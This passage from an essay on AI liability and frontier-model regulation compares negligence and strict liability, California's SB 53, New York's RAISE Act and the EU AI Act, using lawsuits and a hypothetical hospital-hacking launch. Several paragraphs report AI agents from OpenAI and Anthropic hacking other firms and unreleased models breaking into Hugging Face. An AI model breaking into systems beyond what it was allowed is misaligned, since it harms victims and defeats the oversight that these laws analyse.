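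OpenAI's argument is stronger when a user harms someone else. In a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The gunman was guilty of murder regardless of what ChatGPT told him. Whether OpenAI was also at fault depends on what he typed and how its systems responded.

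### "No one could have known"

A developer can rarely know which user will come to harm, but it can often know that some will. In February 2026 more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If a fault seriously affected one in a million of them, it would affect

900,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 900 people a week

So a developer with that many users should expect even very rare failures to happen.

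Sometimes the company can also know about the individual. The Raines allege that OpenAI's automatic system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no intervention followed. If so, OpenAI had the information but had not arranged for anyone or anything to act on it.

The excuse also weakens with time. In May 2024, OpenAI could say with some justification that few people had yet used chatbots as confidants. A year later, it wrote that it had previously seen less use for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus. But the suit against Character.AI was filed in autumn 2024 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). From then on, every developer of a popular chatbot had reason to test how its model behaved in long conversations with distressed teenagers, and could do so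 without new science. Ignorance doesn't excuse developers who should have run these tests, just as it doesn't excuse OpenAI's directors for what they should have found out.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Courts partly avoid the problem of many hands by making a company pay for what its employees do at work, so a family doesn't have to discover which engineer made the mistake. The family must still show that the company is liable, and the Raines rely on both negligence and strict product liability. Courts could also impose strict liability without any defect, as American courts do for activities such as blasting with explosives.

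| Kind of liability | What the injured person must show | What it encourages before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, which caused the harm | Reasonable tests, and records of them |
| Strict product liability | A defective design or missing warning caused the harm | A search for safer designs, and clear warnings |
| Strict liability without a defect | The activity caused the harm | Counting all expected harm as a cost when deciding whether to release |

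An invented example shows how these differ. A new feature would earn its developer $4 million and do $10 million of expected harm. Testing it properly costs $2 million and reduces the harm to $3 million. Because the tests prevent $7 million of harm, skipping them would be negligent. A developer that runs them owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it makes

$4 million − $2 million = $2 million

and releases the feature.

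Suppose a safer design would cost another $1 million and reduce the remaining harm from $3 million to $500,000. A developer that reasonably overlooked this design might not be negligent. Under California's strict liability rules, a jury could still find the original design defective, because the safer one prevents $2.5 million of harm for $1 million. The developer therefore has a reason to keep looking for better designs after it has met the usual standard of care.

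If no such design exists and the developer must pay for all the harm its feature causes, it would make

$4 million − $2 million − $3 million = −$1 million

The developer would then withhold the feature or offer it to fewer people. That is the right result if the feature does more harm than good. But if users gain $6 million beyond what they pay, society loses a worthwhile product because the developer pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit.

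The Raines' claim about the launch fits negligence best, since it concerns what OpenAI's managers did. Their claims about long conversations and the lack of an automatic cut-off fit product liability only if ChatGPT is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. If Judge Schulman agrees with OpenAI on this, the families may have to prove carelessness. The Raines also point to written rules and missing safeguards that OpenAI could have changed, which weakens an objection developers may raise, that nobody can trace a language model's answer to a specific design choice.

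All three kinds of liability depend on proving what caused the harm, which is especially difficult when someone was already at risk. They also discourage only the harms a company expects to pay for. A developer that caused an epidemic could owe far more than it owns, and after a large enough disaster, courts might no longer be functioning. Lawmakers who want precautions against such dangers have to require them before a release, as California, New York and the European Union have begun to do.

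## California, New York and the European Union: what the law requires before a release

A developer can release a frontier model in California, New York or the European Union without permission. All three require large developers to disclose what they know about the most serious dangers, and the EU also requires them to reduce the risk. Of the three, only the EU gives its regulator a way to have a model withdrawn, though US officials used federal export law to force Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

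### The rules in December 2026

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities and review their safeguards before a release. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

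California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, so SB 53 turns voluntary promises into legal duties. But the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. After an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It could apparently relax a rule, release the model a few days later and explain the change weeks after that.

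New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same rules as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements without a new law. Large developers must also give this office a statement of who owns them and whom to contact.

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add others. *Article 55* requires developers to test these models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant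 companies have signed. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for at least state-of-the-art methods unless simpler ones can conclusively rule out the risk.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| By the time of release | Publish a framework and a report on the model | The same, and file an ownership statement | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks |
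| After a serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Report without undue delay |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release on safety grounds | None | None | The Commission can request it and fine a company that refuses |

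Both American acts address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Only three kinds of contribution count: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, and escaping control.

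Both acts apply the argument from marginal risk by excluding information that people can already find elsewhere. However, another general-purpose AI model doesn't count as a source. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's advice on making a virus because a rival's model gives the same advice. This avoids the problem that arose with gpt-oss, where each new release lowered the marginal risk of the next.

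### A launch in seven days

Suppose that on 14 December 2026, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue is a week from offering a new model as a hosted service, and its testers find that the model can guide a moderately skilled criminal through an attack on a hospital's network.

In California, a developer that finds its model could help customers carry out cyberattacks doesn't have to tell any official that day. SB 53 requires prompt reports of incidents, and none has happened yet. About every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model, but this danger comes from customers. The finding may not count as a catastrophic risk anyway, because the act covers cyberattacks only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and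 a criminal who directs the attack is supervising the model.

One of the testers could go to the attorney general. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed this protection. The definition of catastrophic risk narrows it further, so a tester worried about human hackers might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

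The developer had to notify the Commission while building the model, so European officials should already know it exists. A company that has signed the code must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The code lists cyberattacks among its systemic risks, with no exception for attacks that humans direct, so the report should include what the testers found and the safeguards against it.

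In all three jurisdictions, the developer still decides whether to release a model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it, but it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it would probably not finish within a week. The developer could also launch in the United States first, which would leave the Commission with no European release to restrict, even though criminals could still use the model against European hospitals.

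California requires a developer to publish a report on its model no later than the day of release. The developer can leave out details that would endanger public safety or reveal trade secrets, but must keep the full text for five years. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Suppose that in January, criminals use the model to shut down several hospitals and three patients die. New York's act is in force by then, but neither New York nor California requires a report, because fewer than 50 people were hurt, nobody stole the weights and the model never escaped control. If the model had instead attacked on its own and done more than $1 billion of damage, the developer would have had 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. If the hospitals were in the EU, the AI Office could expect a report after a single death, and the code sets deadlines of two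 to 15 days depending on the harm.

The criminals would be guilty of serious crimes wherever the hospitals were. The developer would not have broken either American act just by launching a dangerous model. The attorneys general could seek penalties only if the developer had failed to publish or report what the acts require, misled the public or ignored its own framework. Neither act gives the patients' families compensation, so they would have to sue for negligence or a defective product, as families have done over GPT-4o. A published framework could help them, because it would show what precautions the developer thought necessary.

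The size of the penalties matters too. This developer takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. If launching now rather than a month later is worth $150 million to it, a certain penalty of $1 million would not change its decision. The largest European fine would be

3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

and the developer would do better to wait if the chance of that fine exceeded

$150 million ÷ $1.5 billion = 10%

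A well-funded start-up with little revenue would have even less to fear from the American acts, because these penalties apply only to large developers.

### The EU's powers in use

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can fine a company that refuses. The Commission must give the company a hearing before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine (*Article 101*). Anthropic had neither safeguard when it received the American export order in June.

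So far, officials have mostly asked for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

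In October the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, but lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's text supports both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market, which could exempt the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that come from "the development" of their models. If the exclusion applies, the EU has little power over the internal use that OpenAI considered its riskiest work.

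The power to recall a model is much less useful after an open-weight release, because a recall cannot reach existing copies. The EU does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk, but the rules that apply before release matter most for them.

### The stricter bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a very expensive model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. The bill expressly covered models that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, so it might have stopped the imagined launch. The attorney general could have sued to prevent a violation. Eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

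According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, Newsom thought SB 1047 was too broad and not properly based on risk. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, although a small specialised model could be just as dangerous. This is a fair objection to the threshold, but Newsom signed SB 53, which has a similar one. The more important difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have let a court overrule a developer's judgement about whether a release was reasonable.

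Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 followed, and lobbying weakened it further, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that an earlier draft would have made companies publish risk assessments of the models they use internally. The final act instead requires them to send the state a confidential summary.

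The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The amended act doesn't include the ban. The amendment also cut the largest fines by 90%, so a developer would pay at most $1 million the first time it broke the act and $3 million each time after that (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

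Developers complained that they could not know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. Other industries face the same uncertainty, because negligence law also judges them by what a reasonable company would have done. But a negligence suit usually comes after someone has been hurt, when a court can see what went wrong. Before a release, a judge would have to rely on the same inconclusive tests as the developer. A ban of this kind is most useful in clear cases, such as when a company ignores its own testers, and least useful when experts disagree about a model.

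Licensing would go further by requiring approval before every release of a sufficiently powerful model. Altman suggested this to the US Senate in May 2023. Licensing would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström wants, and let a regulator compare models from different companies. Critics reply that applying for a licence is expensive, which favours the largest companies, and that an agency would struggle to write tests for abilities nobody has seen before.

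In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Such a ban would apply before release, when SB 53 restricts companies very little, but its effect would depend heavily on how well lawmakers defined the forbidden traits.

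California's lawmakers have also returned to stricter ideas. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes one proposal from December. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) examines another, SB 27, which would limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research, much as Amodei has proposed. Mowshowitz supports the bill but would not have a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly. None of these bills is law yet.

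### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried to block state laws like these. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A newer draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would create federal rules and override state laws on developing AI models for three years. As of early December 2026, nobody had formally introduced it (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026)).

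Supporters of a single national law argue that a model released in one state is available in all of them, and that companies should not have to satisfy 50 different regulators. For now, this is mostly a concern about the future. New York copied much of its text from California, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes Illinois' law as having the same basic elements. California also lets its emergency office accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule. A company that complies with one state's law therefore already meets most of the others' requirements, though SB 27 would change that.

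The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have removed the states' rules without replacing them. A federal law that substituted equal or better rules would be hard to object to.

### Who should make the decision?

Disclosure laws leave the release decision with the people who know the model best. They can also adapt faster than detailed rules, which is why the American Enterprise Institute's report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 relies on the companies' expertise and gives government the means to check what they say. In practice, the checking is the weaker part, because officials in California see mainly what a developer chose to test, in a summary the developer wrote, and SB 53 gives them no right to examine the model.

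A regulator's approval would fix this only if the regulator could understand what it was approving. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. California's reports go to an office known mainly for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's go to one that supervises banks and insurers.

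The approval of Boeing's 737 MAX showed both dangers, incompetence and capture by industry. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and its staff did not fully understand new flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, killing 346 people. AI regulators face a similar temptation to rely on developers' employees because few people have the necessary skills. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its authors had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another author worked for the California office that receives the incident reports. None of them did anything wrong by changing jobs, but a regulator whose staff expect to work for AI developers may hesitate to refuse those companies.

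Approval can also work well. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Under the law of the time, the drug could go on sale unless the regulator objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing it, could not prove that it was dangerous, but she kept asking for better evidence. While she waited, doctors elsewhere found that it caused severe birth defects. Kelsey needed the power to delay the drug and enough knowledge to recognise a poor answer, but she didn't need to know more about it than its maker did.

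An AI regulator could start with the same limited power, since it would need fewer experts to find gaps in a developer's evidence than to certify that a model was safe. In the hospital example, an official could then delay the launch until the developer had shown that its safeguards stopped the attacks. But Kelsey's delay worked because other countries were already using the drug. A regulator that delays a model everywhere at once may learn much less, so it should name the tests it is waiting for, as with gpt-oss.

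Lawmakers can decide separately whether approval relieves the developer of liability. In the United States, federal approval protects the makers of some high-risk medical devices from many lawsuits, but it doesn't generally protect the makers of brand-name drugs who failed to warn patients. The drug rule suits AI better, because a developer whose licence protected it from lawsuits would have a reason to do only what the regulator asked, even if it knew of a danger the regulator had missed.

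### What a legislature answers for

If a legislature passes no law, the default rule is that the developer decides when to release a model and courts deal with any harm afterwards. Passing no law can be a reasonable choice. Ziosi describes the dilemma that legislating early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Lawmakers who vote against a badly designed bill have not neglected their duty, even if something later goes wrong.

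Lawmakers can be blamed for a harm only if a law they could reasonably have passed would probably have prevented it. California said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both that law and the earlier SB 1047, said that Governor Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But SB 1047 probably would not have prevented the break-in, because its ban did not apply to training and testing, which is what OpenAI was doing. It might well have required OpenAI to report the break-in within 72 hours. Newsom can therefore take some of the blame for officials' ignorance of such incidents, but hardly for the attack itself. The EU has a stronger law, yet Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that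 the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Uncertainty is a weaker excuse when lawmakers have already recognised a danger. SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the possible catastrophic risks and mention malicious use, yet its definition leaves out attacks that a human directs. Criminals were carrying out such attacks with AI in autumn 2026. The legislature might not have foreseen how fast they would spread, but it can correct the definition now, and another year of delay would be much harder to defend. From January 2027 it will also receive annual reports on incidents and advice on whether the act still covers the right models. Legislators who ask for evidence so that they can decide later take on a duty to read it and respond.

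Responsibility is also divided among legislators, because one vote in a large chamber rarely decides the outcome. A governor who vetoes a bill bears more responsibility, as does a committee chair who prevents a vote. Congress would also take on more responsibility by overriding state laws than by doing nothing. California can still protect people if Congress doesn't act, but if Congress stopped California from acting and provided no protection of its own, Congress would have caused the resulting gap.
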